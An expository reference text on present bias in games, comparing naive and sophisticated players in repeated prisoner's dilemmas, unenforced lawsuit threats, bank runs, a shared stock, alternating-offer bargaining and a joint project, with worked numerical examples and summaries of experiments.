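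The sophisticated player in the prisoner's dilemma avoids this difficulty because delay lowers her payoff. The smoker is willing to wait any finite time, since quitting in ten years is worth as much to her as quitting tomorrow. But amends made n periods from now are worth 4 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls towards 0, the value of never making them. Cingiz and colleagues prove that a consistent plan without randomizing exists whenever the payoff from stopping later and later does not end up above the payoff from never stopping. Discounting ensures this in the amends problem.

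They also extend O'Donoghue and Rabin's finding that sophisticated people act earlier than naive ones. Because a game can have many equilibria, they compare sets of equilibria. For every approximate sophisticated equilibrium, there is a naive one in which the probability of stopping is no higher at any date, and for every approximate naive equilibrium, there is a sophisticated one in which it is no lower. The naive person can still stop sooner in particular pairs of equilibria. If all payoffs are zero, for instance, any behaviour is an equilibrium for either type. In the amends problem, the ordering is clear because the naive player never stops defecting.

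### Why the harsher partner protects her

The naive player cooperates with a grim-trigger partner and gets 1 in every period. Against tit-for-tat, which gives her strictly more options, she defects and gets 2 once and then nothing. Defecting leads to permanent mutual defection with either partner, so it is worth 2 in both cases. She values it correctly against grim trigger because she knows that partner will never cooperate again. Against tit-for-tat she values it at 5.6, and the extra 3.6 is the value of amends that she will not make.

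Present bias also makes a forgiving partner less effective against a player who forecasts her own play correctly, if she can stick to her plan. With β = 0.5, the minimum δ for cooperation rises from 1/2 to 2/3 against grim trigger, but from 1/2 to 1 against tit-for-tat, because the 2 she gains next period must be worth at least the 1 she gives up now. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (Kang, 2025) reports the same contrast from theory and simulations. Present bias makes forgiving strategies, including tit-for-tat with or without extra forgiveness, harder to sustain in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategies. Kang finds no significant effect on punitive strategies such as grim trigger.

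Impatience causes the effect that Kang describes, and naivety adds to it. In the example, β alone produces the temptation of 0.1, and the sophisticated player can resist it because she expects to be slow to make amends. The naive player wrongly expects to make amends promptly. This false confidence removes her reason to resist and then turns a lapse that should have led to one period of −1 into a permanent breakdown.

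### When some defections are mistakes

If people sometimes defect by accident, nobody would choose a partner who never forgives. Suppose the player accidentally defects one time in twenty when trying to cooperate, and there are no other mistakes. A grim-trigger partner stops cooperating for good after the first slip, while a tit-for-tat partner requires one period of amends. A partner between the two might require two periods.

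The table gives the value of the relationship to a player without present bias and to a naive player with β = 0.5. Both values are totals discounted at 0.9 per period, with no extra weight on the present, so that the columns are comparable. Without mistakes, lasting cooperation would be worth 10.

| Partner | Player without present bias | Naive player |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 9.6 | 2 |
| Cooperates again after two periods of amends | 8.9 | 7.2 |
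| Grim trigger | 7.2 | 7.2 |

A player without present bias does best with the most forgiving partner. Against grim trigger, she loses more than a quarter of the value of cooperation to a slip that happens once in twenty periods on average. The naive player does far worse with tit-for-tat than with any of the other partners, because she deliberately defects in the first period and never makes amends.

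Asking for two periods of amends is a useful compromise for a partner who does not know whether the other player is naive or will actually make amends. For a naive player, planning to defect and then accept a payoff of −1 for two periods is worth only about 4.8, even without accidental slips, against 5.5 for cooperating, so she does not defect on purpose. After an accidental defection she still postpones her amends forever, so she does no better than under grim trigger. If the player does make amends, this partner's strategy saves most of what grim trigger would destroy.

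Experiments support the case for forgiveness when moves are subject to error, though not specifically for naive players. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the game sometimes changed the move they had chosen. Where the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. A naive player would have even less reason to cooperate today against a lenient partner than against tit-for-tat, since a single defection would go unpunished.

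Grim trigger's protection also depends on the player believing that amends are useless, and people do not always act as if they believe it. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), subjects played against robots that they knew were playing grim trigger. Some subjects cooperated after they had already defected, which could only lose them points. This error was less common among subjects who scored higher on a measure of cognition. Confusion is the obvious explanation, but a person who vaguely feels that a relationship can always be mended would make the same mistake, and grim trigger would not protect her.

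A partner who can see intentions can avoid both risks. In another experiment, led by Rand and Fudenberg, moves were again subject to error, but each player could see what the other had intended. Players cooperated about as much as in games without errors, and most responded only to intentions. Such a partner could forgive every slip but no deliberate defection, which would keep the naive player cooperating. However, the partner would have to judge the naive player by the move intended for today and ignore any plans for tomorrow, because the naive player sincerely intends to make amends tomorrow and says so every day.

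A partner who cannot see the player's intentions has to infer her type from her delays, which are poor evidence. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider an observer who sees only when a person completes a task before a deadline, while the task's difficulty and benefits vary at random from day to day. A person with no present bias may wait because she hopes for an easier day. In one of their examples, her completion times look almost identical to those of someone with β = 0.7 who faces a different distribution of difficulty. They prove that unless the observer assumes a particular form for that distribution, he cannot use completion times to rule out that the person has no present bias. In the amends example, making amends is equally hard every day and the naive player delays forever, which would reveal her type. In a real relationship,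 making amends is easier on some days than on others, so a partner who has waited three weeks for an apology cannot be sure what the delay means.

A more direct remedy is to let the player commit in advance. Asheim considers a device that lets a person commit herself, at no cost, to doing the task in the next period. He finds that everyone except the fully naive person strictly wants it, and the fully naive person has no reason to refuse, since she expects to do the task then anyway. Suppose the player could bind herself in each period to cooperate in the next. She would still defect in the first period, when nothing bound her. She would then make amends in the second period and keep cooperating, because in every period she wants her next self to cooperate. Her payoffs would be 2, −1 and then 1 forever, which is the plan worth 5.6 that she had in mind when she defected.

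## A threat the player wrongly expects to carry out

In the examples so far, the naive player was tempted to break off cooperation, but she can also be the one who has to enforce it. Enforcement was easy for the grim-trigger partner, who loses nothing by defecting against a player who defects. Many other punishments hurt the punisher. A person who sues or goes on strike loses money at once and benefits later, if at all, and present bias discourages this kind of action most.

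### A lawsuit that never comes

This example was made up for this reference. A player has an agreement with a partner. In each period, she gets 1 if he keeps it and nothing if he breaks it, while he gains 1 by breaking it. In the period after a breach, she can take him to court. This lowers her payoff by 6 and his by 3, and the court makes him keep the agreement from the next period on. If she doesn't go to court in that period, her claim lapses and he can ignore the agreement forever. Both players have β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

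Before any breach, the naive player expects to sue if one occurs. She expects to have no present bias by then, so she would weigh a cost of 6 against later payoffs of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the other player does break the agreement, the 6 is due today and she counts the later payoffs at only half, or 4.5, so she does not sue. A partially naive player with β̂ = 0.7 makes the same mistake, since she expects to weigh 6 against 6.3. Any β̂ of at least 2/3 is enough to produce this mistake.

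The outcome depends on whether the partner expects her to sue. If he does, breaking the agreement gains him 1 today and loses him 3 tomorrow. He values that loss at 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so he keeps the agreement. If he expects her to let the breach pass, he expects to lose nothing and breaks it.

If the other player also wrongly expects her to carry out the threat, he complies in every period, and she gets all the benefits of a threat that would fail if he tested it. Neither of them discovers the mistake, because her forecast is about what she would do if he didn't comply, and he complies as long as they both believe it. The player who kept postponing amends to a tit-for-tat partner, by contrast, could have noticed her mistake, because she contradicted her own forecast in every period.

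The Strotz–Pollak equilibrium that Chade and colleagues use rules this arrangement out, because it requires every planned choice to be one the player would actually make, even in situations that never occur. A sophisticated player with the same preferences could not rely on the threat, and a partner who knew she would not carry it out would break the agreement. So a naive player can sustain a cooperative path that a sophisticated one cannot, but only because her partner wrongly expects her to carry out the threat.

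The naive player also differs from a bluffer, who knows she would back down and might reveal this in her manner to an observant partner. The naive player means her threat, so her partner cannot tell from her sincerity whether she will carry it out. Her record elsewhere, such as a gym membership she never uses, would be better evidence.

Accidents would also reveal that she won't sue. Suppose the partner breaks the agreement by mistake one period in twenty. The player then gets 1 per period until the first slip and nothing afterwards, which is worth about 6.6 in total if she discounts at 0.9 with no extra weight on the present. The agreement would be worth 10 without slips, and about 7.5 to a player who really did sue after the first slip. So even with regular accidents, the false threat provides most of the value of a true one.

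If the claim never lapsed, the naive player could more easily keep her self-image. After a breach, suing at once is worth −6 + 4.5 = −1.5 to her, never suing is worth 0, and suing next period is worth 0.45 × (−6 + 9) = 1.35. She therefore keeps putting the lawsuit off, as she did with amends. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a naive agent puts off a task with a final date until that date if the immediate cost is large enough compared with the cost of waiting. A time limit would not help the player here, because suing is still worth −1.5 on the last day and she can let the day pass.

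The partner gains from breaking the agreement even if he expects her to sue just one period later than she promised. He can then break it twice before he has to pay, which he values at 1 + 0.45 − 0.405 × 3, or about 0.24, compared with 0 for complying.

### What a binding penalty is worth to her

A sophisticated player knows that she would not sue after a breach, so she might leave a deposit of 2 with a third party, who keeps it if she ever fails to sue. After a breach, suing would then be worth −1.5 and not suing −2, so she would sue. The partner knows this and complies, and she never loses the deposit. Any deposit above 1.5 works. She would pay up to 5.5 for the arrangement, because an agreement kept from today on is worth 5.5 to her and she gets nothing without the deposit.

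A naive player sees no reason to pay for the forfeit as long as she thinks her partner believes her threat. If she learns that he doubts it, she expects him to break the agreement today and expects to sue tomorrow, which is worth 1.35 to her. Compliance from today on is worth 5.5, so she would pay up to 4.15 for the forfeit to convince him. In fact, she needs the forfeit to make herself sue, which she wrongly expects to do without it.

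So her choice depends on what she expects of herself and on what she thinks he expects of her, which game theorists call a second-order belief. This belief can matter even before the relationship starts. With a setup cost of 2, she would enter the agreement if she thought he believed her, since 5.5 is more than 2, but would decline if she knew he doubted her, since 1.35 is less than 2. When he does doubt her, she loses 2 if she thinks he believes her and nothing if she knows he doubts her, although she is equally wrong about herself in both cases.

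### Two rules for predicting the other player

Any theory of games with naive players needs a rule for second-order beliefs. Sarafidis (2004), in *Inter-temporal Price Discrimination with Time Inconsistent Consumers*, proposed two ways of solving such games while studying a monopolist who sells to naive consumers. Sarafidis found that the two give different answers when players are naive, although methods of these two kinds give the same answers in ordinary finite games with perfect information, where players move in turn and see every earlier move.

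Akin's *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games* (2005) describes both methods for a naive player facing a time-consistent one who knows her type. In each, every self of the naive player has a complete plan for the rest of the game but carries out only its first move. The time-consistent player responds to the moves she actually makes. The methods differ in what the naive player believes about him.

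Under the method that Sarafidis calls "equilibrium", she knows his strategy, as though he had announced it in advance, but may not understand why he plays it. Each of her selves chooses the best plan against it. Akin also requires subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must form an equilibrium even in situations that never occur. Otherwise a player could announce threats that he would not carry out.

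Under naive backward induction, she works out his strategy herself. She starts from the end of the game, puts herself in his place at each step, and assumes he shares her beliefs about her own future play. She can therefore mispredict his moves as well as her own.

Both methods assume that he knows what she will really do. Under both, he therefore breaks the agreement in the lawsuit example, and neither allows cooperation to rest on a threat that won't be carried out. The methods differ on whether she sets up the agreement. Under "equilibrium" she knows that he will break it, expects to have to sue, and does not pay the 2. Under naive backward induction she reasons that he must expect a lawsuit and will therefore comply, so she pays. She is then surprised when he breaks the agreement, and surprised again in the next period when she does not sue.

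It is hard to say which is more realistic. It seems plausible that someone who has watched the other player deal with many people would know his strategy without understanding it, while working it out by introspection seems more natural at a first meeting. The same choice arises for a naive leader in *Chasing Contests* (2024), a paper on a contest between a leader and a chaser. It takes an approach like Sarafidis's "equilibrium", adding a fictitious leader without present bias to represent the future selves the real leader expects. The leader responds to the chaser's actual strategy. The paper mentions that the leader might instead predict the chaser's behaviour from his own mistaken view of himself.

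### Assuming that the other player sees things as you do

The perception-perfect outcome extends O'Donoghue and Rabin's perception-perfect strategy to two-player games. Each player can see how present-biased the other is now, but has to forecast how present-biased both of them will be later, and may get either forecast wrong. The concept assumes that each player believes the other shares her forecasts. She works out the equilibrium implied by her forecasts and makes her move in it. He does the same with his, so the outcome may combine moves from two different equilibria.

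This concept does allow cooperation to rest on a threat the player wrongly expects to carry out. If the partner sees that she is impatient today but believes she will be patient tomorrow, he expects her to sue, so he complies. If he correctly predicts her later bias, he breaks the agreement, and she is as surprised as under naive backward induction.

The perception-perfect outcome differs from the result of naive backward induction in the following two-player game. Both players have β = 0.5 and no long-run discounting. In period 1 the first player can end the game or pass the move to the second. In period 2 the second player can take a fixed payoff or wait until period 3, when he will choose between an immediate payoff and a larger one that comes a period later.

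| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player ends it | 10 | 10 | Period 1 |
| Second player settles | 24 | 9 | Period 3 |
| He waits, then takes the quick payoff | 2 | 8 | Period 3 |
| He waits, then takes the larger payoff | 5 | 11 | Period 4 |

In period 3, he would take the quick payoff, because 8 now is worth more to him than half of 11. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this in period 2, so he compares half of 9 with half of 8 and settles. If he is naive, he expects to hold out for the 11, so he compares half of 9 with half of 11, waits, and ends up with 8.

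Suppose the second player is naive and the first player correctly predicts his later present bias. Under naive backward induction, she also knows that he is unaware of it. She sees that passing the move would bring her 2, so she ends the game and takes 10. In the perception-perfect outcome, she assumes that he knows about his bias because she knows about it. She expects him to settle, values the 24 at 12, and passes the move. He waits, and she gets 2.

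The two concepts give different answers here because the second player's move in period 2 depends on his forecast of himself. To predict that move, the first player has to know what he believes as well as how he will feel. The concepts agree in the lawsuit example, because after a breach the player refuses to sue whether or not she foresaw refusing. They differ in the amends example, where a partner who thinks the player knows her own bias can expect her to make amends after a short delay, but a naive player never makes them.

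The assumption that other people share one's own forecasts makes such games much easier to solve, including those with simultaneous moves. It also rules out a player who knows that the other mispredicts her own behavior and takes advantage of it. This seems a serious omission for long relationships, in which a partner has time to notice that she keeps breaking her promises to herself. The assumption is easier to accept between strangers.

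### Beliefs about beliefs in a bank run

Later work specifies what each type of player believes about the other's beliefs, instead of using a fixed rule. It finds that a naive player's second-order beliefs can change the solution of even simple games. Its applications include bank runs, and an example built for this reference shows why they are a natural case.

The player and a partner without present bias both have money in a bank, and both have δ = 0.9. Today either can withdraw 5. If only one of them does, the bank fails and the other recovers 2 in the next period. If both leave their money in, the bank will have 10 in cash next period. If only one withdraws then, that person gets all 10 and the other gets 2 one period later. If both withdraw then, they get 5 each. If neither does, each receives 14 one period later.

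The player has β = 0.5 and is naive. She expects that next period she will compare 10 with 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 and leave her money in. In fact she will compare 10 with 6.3 and withdraw. If the partner foresees this, he withdraws today, because if he waits, the most he can get is 5 by withdrawing alongside her next period, which is worth 4.5 today.

Her decision today depends on what she thinks he expects. If she thinks that he trusts her, she expects each of them to end up with 14, which she values at 0.405 × 14 = 5.67, so she leaves her money in. If he in fact withdraws, she is left with 2. If she knows that he doubts her, she expects the bank to fail and withdraws her 5 as well, even though she believes the run is groundless.

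If the partner shares her error, both leave their money in today, and next period she takes the 10 and leaves him with 2. In the lawsuit example, neither of them discovered the shared error, because she never had to decide whether to sue as long as he complied. In the bank example, she faces the decision they both mispredict because he trusts her and leaves his money in. A false forecast can support cooperation forever only if cooperation keeps the mispredicted choice from coming up.

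### Whether to tell her

A partner who knows more about the player than she does can decide whether to tell her. In the lawsuit example he is better off keeping quiet, because if he revealed that he expected no lawsuit, she would buy the binding forfeit and he would have to comply.

*Intertemporal price discrimination with time-inconsistent consumers* (Flesch, Méder and colleagues, 2023) finds the opposite for a monopolist who sells a durable good to present-biased consumers over time, whose sales and profits are highest when consumers correctly predict their own later preferences. The seller's prices and profits depend on these predictions and also on consumers' second-order beliefs. The seller therefore cannot exploit their naivety, and could gain by telling them about their bias or by letting them know what it believes about them. So whether a better-informed partner wants to correct a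 naive player's mistake depends on whether the mistake helps or hurts him.

A player can also exploit another player's false belief about her. In *Intentional time inconsistency*, two players without present bias draw on a common resource, and one knows that the other suspects her of present bias. The paper works out when she gains by pretending to be present-biased, and distinguishes pretending to be naive from pretending to be sophisticated. The naive player in the lawsuit example also benefits from a false reputation, but she believes it herself.

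### Why the disagreement is hard to model

Game theorists normally assume that players facing uncertainty start from the same probabilities, called a common prior, and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Kwon (2019), in *Behavioral Players in a Game*, argues that this assumption cannot account for the disagreement between a naive player and a well-informed partner. The naive player gives probability zero to being present-biased later, although she will be. To reach that belief from a common prior, she would have to have seen evidence that a present-biased person could never see.

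For the same reason, learning what her partner thinks does not change her mind. She can believe that he considers her naive and still be certain that he is wrong. He has to accept that her certainty rests on no evidence. If he thought it came from something she had seen, he would have to conclude that he was the one mistaken.

Suppose the player was sure that her partner would comply, but he breaks the agreement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, doesn't determine what she should believe after an event to which she had assigned probability zero. She might decide that he miscalculated and go on expecting to carry out her threat to sue, or she might wonder whether he knew something about her. Kwon concludes that the standard definitions of equilibrium have to change for games like this, because they leave open how she should respond. Her own failure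 to sue in the next period is a second, more informative surprise. Theories differ on what a player learns from it, and Gans and Landry (2016), in *Procrastination in Teams*, show that the choice of theory can decide whether naivety hurts or helps a team.

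## Expecting only the other side to be impatient: a shared resource and a negotiation

In the lawsuit and the bank run, much depended on whether the partner shared the player's wrong forecast of herself. Experiments suggest that partners often don't share it, because people expect others to put things off but don't expect it of themselves. When two such people deal with each other, each expects to be the patient one.

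### What people expect of themselves and of others

Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, surveyed 57 students on the first day of an accounting course. For a later project, each student had to choose a company to analyze and email the choice to the instructor by 2 April. Waiting was risky because no two students could analyze the same company. On average, the students expected to send the email 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to send it 9 days before. They actually sent it an average of 7 days before. Among students who answered both questions, 58 percent expected to be earlier than their classmates and 12 percent expected to be later.

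A student can be late without being present-biased, perhaps because she didn't foresee how busy she would be. Fedyk's laboratory experiment measures present bias more directly. Over four weeks, participants did a dull task, pressing a key whenever an asterisk appeared on a screen, and chose how many extra one-minute rounds to do at various wages. They made some choices ahead of time and others on the day. Some also predicted what they would choose on the day. The gap between the early and same-day choices measures present bias, and the gap between the early choices and the predictions measures how much present bias people expect to have.

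The 198 people who finished the experiment chose an average of 30.0 rounds ahead of time and 26.5 on the day. They predicted almost no drop in their own choices and expected other participants to cut back by about 1.4 rounds, less than half the actual drop. Fedyk (2025), in the published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté*, estimates a present-bias factor (β) of 0.82 from such choices, while participants' beliefs imply 0.87 for others and 1.03 for themselves. By this measure, participants are fully naive about their own present bias but nearly sophisticated about that of others.

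The participants with the largest gap also tended to be more optimistic about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have, relative to others, so part of the error may concern their circumstances and not their impatience. In *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016) present a theory in which people benefit from optimism about their own work, and which predicts that paying them for accurate forecasts makes them less optimistic. Fedyk paid some participants for correct predictions and found no significant difference, but the bonuses were only 10 to 40 cents. Augenblick and Rabin, whom Fedyk cites, used a similar task and also found that people hardly anticipate their own present bias.

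People may know themselves better in familiar matters. *Sophistication about Self-Control* (Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues, 2021) compared ideal, predicted and actual body weights in a representative German survey. About a third of people were time-consistent, in that their actual weight matched their ideal. Slightly more than half of the rest at least partly predicted that they would miss their ideal. Weight is a rough measure of self-control, since it also depends on illness and metabolism. But most adults have years of experience with their own weight and none with tasks such as spotting asterisks, so full naivety may be more typical of new situations than of long relationships.

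### Taking from a common stock

Suppose two players share a stock of size 1 that does not grow. In periods 1 and 2, both take some at the same time, and in period 3 they split the rest equally. A player who consumes c gets utility ∛c, which rises more slowly as c grows. There is no long-run discounting (δ = 1), β is 0.5, and each player can see that the other is present-biased today.

What a player takes in period 1 depends on what she expects to happen to the remainder, so the calculation starts with period 2. If she leaves one more unit then, she gets only half of it back in period 3, because her partner gets the other half. She therefore takes an amount a₂ at which the last unit taken is worth as much to her as half a unit in period 3, discounted by β. With cube-root utility this means

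a₂/c₃ = (2/β)^(3/2),

where c₃ is what each player gets in period 3. A player with β = 0.5 takes 8 times c₃, while a player without present bias takes 2.83 times c₃. If both are present-biased, each takes 44 percent of the remaining stock in period 2 and gets 6 percent in period 3. If neither is, the shares are 37 and 13 percent.

In period 1, a player compares what she takes now with what she expects to get from the remainder, W. Before present bias, W is worth S × ∛W to her, where S is the sum of the cube roots of the two shares she expects. The best amount to take, a₁, satisfies

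a₁/W = (βS)^(−3/2).

A player who is naive about both of them expects shares of 37 and 13 percent, so S is 1.225 and she takes 2.09 times W. A player who is sophisticated about both expects a more uneven split of 44 and 6 percent, which lowers S to 1.145, and she takes 2.31 times W.

A player who is naive about herself but sophisticated about her partner expects to take 2.83 times c₃ in period 2 and him to take 8 times c₃. That would give her 22 percent of the remainder in period 2 and him 62 percent, with 8 percent left for each in period 3. She therefore expects to get only 30 percent of whatever she leaves, instead of half. This lowers her S to 1.031, and she takes 2.70 times W.

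The table below gives the amounts in the perception-perfect outcome, in which each player assumes that the other shares her forecasts. The last column uses β = 0.5 for all players, so its entry in the first row shows what the patient outcome would be worth to a present-biased player.

| Each player's forecast | Takes in period 1 | Takes in period 2 | Gets in period 3 | Total value in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
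| No present bias, correctly forecast | 0.298 | 0.149 | 0.053 | 1.121 |
| Naive about both | 0.403 | 0.086 | 0.011 | 1.070 |
| Sophisticated about both | 0.411 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 1.065 |
| Naive about herself only | 0.478 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.984 |

The order of the first-period amounts is the same for any β between 0 and 1 and any utility function c^ρ with ρ between 0 and 1. With partial naivety, the last row moves gradually towards the one above it. For example, if each player correctly predicts the other's present bias but her own β̂ is 0.7, each takes 0.444 in period 1.

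### Why sophistication hurts and self-deception hurts more

A sole owner of the stock cannot lose by predicting her own behaviour correctly. With the same utility function, she would take 0.596 in period 1 if sophisticated and 0.586 if naive, and she would value the sophisticated plan very slightly more. The sophisticated owner takes more because she knows her later self will spend too fast.

When two players share the stock, a correct forecast gives both of them this reason to take more, and each also knows that the other will be greedy in period 2. Each responds sensibly, but they leave less for each other and both end up worse off than two naive players. The difference is small (1.065 against 1.070), and somewhat larger in long-run utility, which sets β to 1 (1.387 against 1.401).

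Players who are naive only about themselves lose much more, partly because each fears the other's later greed. Such a player also misjudges what her partner will do today. She assumes that he shares her beliefs about their later play, so she thinks he expects to get most of the remainder. That would give him a reason to take less now, and she predicts that he will take only 0.345. She takes 0.478 and expects 0.177 to be left. He reasons the same way about her and also takes 0.478, which leaves 0.044.

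Two further calculations, made for this reference, separate these mistakes. In the first, each player correctly predicts what the other takes in period 1 but expects the other to take 62 percent of the remainder in period 2. Each then takes 0.422 in period 1, only slightly more than sophisticated players do. In the second, each player knows the other's whole strategy, as under Sarafidis's "equilibrium", including that the other will take 44 percent of the remainder, but is still wrong about her own patience. Each then takes 0.408, slightly less than sophisticated players do.

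So the stock is nearly exhausted only if each player underestimates his own impatience, judges the other's realistically, and predicts the other's moves by assuming that both see the situation the same way. Two fishermen who have watched each other's catches for years would be unlikely to make that last assumption, even if each still thought himself the more restrained.

The size of the effect also depends on how strong the present bias is. With Fedyk's estimates (a true β of 0.82, a belief of 0.87 about the other, and full naivety about oneself), each player would take 0.344 in period 1. Sophisticated players with the same β would take 0.335 and fully naive ones 0.333, compared with 0.298 for players without present bias. At this level of bias, most of the extra amount taken comes from impatience, and the differences in forecasts add little.

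### A negotiation that never ends

In a negotiation, the same pair of beliefs does far more harm. In the standard model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, one period passes and the other player makes a proposal. They alternate until one accepts. If they never agree, both get nothing.

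Suppose first that a player's discount factor between one period and the next is always the same, and call it d for the proposer and e for the responder. The proposer offers just enough to make the responder indifferent between accepting now and proposing next period. So the proposer keeps x = 1 − ey, where y is what the responder would keep as the next proposer. By the same reasoning y = 1 − dx. Together these give

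x = (1 − e)/(1 − de).

A more patient player gets a larger share because she loses less by waiting. Two players with a discount factor of 0.9 agree at once, and the proposer keeps a share of 0.526.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a present-biased player discounts an agreement next period by a factor of 0.45 relative to one today. Two sophisticated players therefore bargain as if their discount factors were 0.45, and the responder accepts 0.310 at once. If both players are naive about themselves and each other, they expect factors of 0.9 from the next period on. The responder expects to keep 0.526 as the next proposer, which is worth 0.45 × 0.526 = 0.237 to him today. The proposer expects this too, so she offers 0.237 and he accepts. They agree at once because they have the same forecasts, even though those forecasts are wrong.

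Now suppose that each player is naive about herself and sophisticated about the other. The first player expects that next period her discount factor will be 0.9 and his will be 0.45. As the next proposer, he would then keep only (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.405) = 0.168. She offers him what that is worth to him today, 0.45 × 0.168, or about 0.076. But he expects that he will be patient next period and she will not, so he expects to keep (1 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.405) = 0.924. That is worth 0.416 to him today, so he refuses. Next period he offers her 0.076 and she holds out for 0.416, so they never agree and both get nothing.

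The gap is smaller when the players are less naive, but any gap prevents agreement. If each has a β̂ of 0.51 for herself, the first player offers 0.307 and the other wants 0.312, so they lose the whole pie over half a percent of it. This result depends on both being completely certain. A proposer with even slight doubts about what the other would accept would add a little to the offer to be safe. With Fedyk's estimates, the gap is too wide for that, because the proposer would offer 0.25 and the responder would want 0.54. These estimates still produce deadlock here, although they made little difference to the shared stock.

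Some mistakes cause only a delay. Suppose the first player is naive about both of them and the second is sophisticated about both. She offers 0.237 and he wants 0.310, so he refuses. When his turn comes, he offers her 0.310, and she accepts because she expected to settle for 0.237. If the players are instead sophisticated about themselves and naive about each other, they agree immediately. The proposer overestimates how patient the other will be and offers 0.416 to someone who would have accepted 0.076.

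### When a false belief pays

Akin studies a negotiation between a naive player and a player without present bias who knows that she is naive. Under naive backward induction, in which she works out his strategy from her own beliefs, her false forecast can help her. If he proposes first, she gets 0.237, whereas a sophisticated player in her place gets 0.076. She wrongly expects to be patient from the next period on, so she would refuse anything less than 0.237, and he has to meet her demand. In the lawsuit example, a partner who knew that she would not sue could safely break the agreement, but here he knows that she would refuse a low offer.

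She still does worse than a player without present bias, who would get 0.474 in the same position. When she proposes first, naivety hurts her at these values of β and δ. She offers him 0.474, but he refuses because he knows she will accept 0.237 next period. Getting that share one period late is worth 0.107 to her at the start, while a sophisticated proposer gets 0.168 immediately. With δ = 0.99, the naive proposer gets 0.123 and the sophisticated one 0.020, so a naive player does better than a sophisticated one regardless of who proposes first.

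Her advantage also depends on how she predicts him. Under Sarafidis's "equilibrium", she knows he will treat her as always impatient, and she can do no better than accept 0.076, the same as a sophisticated player.

Akin finds that two naive players never agree under naive backward induction, even though each knows that the other is naive. The proposer offers 0.237, assuming that the responder expects her to be patient. But the responder knows that she will be impatient next period. He plans to offer her 0.237 then and keep 0.763, which is worth 0.343 to him today, so he refuses. Under "equilibrium", the same two players agree at once, and the responder gets 0.310.

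### What refusals can teach

The deadlock lasts forever only if no number of refusals changes the players' beliefs. Akin thinks people learn in some settings, and gives the example of a student who buys a gym pass every semester, hardly uses it, and eventually stops buying it. He also cites a study of health clubs in which DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members with monthly or annual contracts would on average have saved money by paying per visit. They attribute much of the later cancellation of these contracts to learning. If people need months to learn about their gym habits, they may not learn much during a negotiation.

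Akin models learning between a naive player and a player without present bias, and finds that it delays agreement. If a single refusal is enough to make the naive player sophisticated, the other player can make an offer he knows she will refuse, in order to bargain with a sophisticated player next period. With δ = 0.9, he does better by settling now, which gives him 0.763, than by waiting, which has a discounted value of 0.749. With δ = 0.91, waiting is already better. With δ = 0.95, waiting gives him 0.863 and settling 0.756. The naive player then gets a share of 0.091 one period late, when she could have had 0.244 at once.

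In Akin's model of gradual learning, the player starts with some probability that she will be present-biased later, and each refusal raises it. If this probability is initially one in ten and counts as much as ten observations, it is three in twelve after two refusals. In an example using this rule, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the other player could settle at once by giving her 0.072. After two refusals she would accept 0.035, so he waits for two periods. He waits no longer because she learns less from each further refusal. If her belief is firm enough, he settles immediately. Akin calculates that with δ = 0.995 this happens if her initial probability is about 1 in 3,050 or less and counts as that many observations.

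Akin only conjectures that learning would lead two naive players to agree at some date. Applying the same learning rule to the deadlock above, where each player offers 0.076 and wants 0.416, suggests that whether they agree depends on how fast they learn. If one refusal made both players sophisticated, they would agree in the next period and lose little. If they learned gradually, starting from one in ten, the gap between offer and demand would still be 0.13 after ten refusals and 0.02 after a hundred. It would never close completely, because any remaining naivety about oneself prevents agreement. With δ = 0.9, a pie divided after a hundred periods is worth less than one ten-thousandth of its original value.

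They could agree much sooner by learning about each other. If the first player believed that her partner would refuse anything below 0.416, she would offer him that and keep 0.584. She prefers this to waiting, since she expects to get 0.832 next period and values that at only 0.374 today. He could truthfully tell her that he would refuse anything less, but she may think he is bluffing, because she is sure that he will be impatient next period and settle for 0.168.

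## Two naive partners on a joint project with a deadline

Unlike the negotiation, a joint project usually has a deadline. Any work that one partner leaves undone today may fall to the other tomorrow. Gans and Landry use such a project to study a moment that the earlier examples left out, when a naive player who was certain she would not be present-biased finds that she is. They ask how this discovery affects her beliefs about her partner.

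### Three tasks in two periods

Two players have two periods to complete three identical tasks. In each period, each player decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to do one task at a cost of c. If they complete all three, each gets 1. Both have the same present-bias factor β, and there is no long-run discounting. Gans and Landry assume that c is below β/(1 + β), so the project is worth finishing even for a player who does a task in both periods. In the first period, she values the payoff at β and her total cost at c + βc. The example below uses β = 0.5 and c = 0.2, values chosen for this reference. With this β, the limit on c is 1/3.

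With two tasks, either player could finish the project alone. With four, both would have to work in both periods, so neither could gain by waiting. With three, the project can still be finished if one player skips one period.

In the second period, effort and payoff come at the same time, so present bias makes no difference. If two tasks remain, Gans and Landry assume that both players work, and each ends up with 0.8. If one task remains, each player would prefer that the other do it, and each works with probability 0.8. At that probability, each is indifferent between doing the task, which yields 0.8 for certain, and leaving it, which yields 1 with probability 0.8. If all three tasks remain, the project fails.

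Each player can therefore expect 0.8 from the second period as long as somebody works in the first. Working in the first period is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 to a player. Waiting is worth 0.4 if her partner works and nothing if he doesn't, so she wants to work only if he doesn't. The best outcome for the pair is for exactly one of them to work in the first period and both to work in the second.

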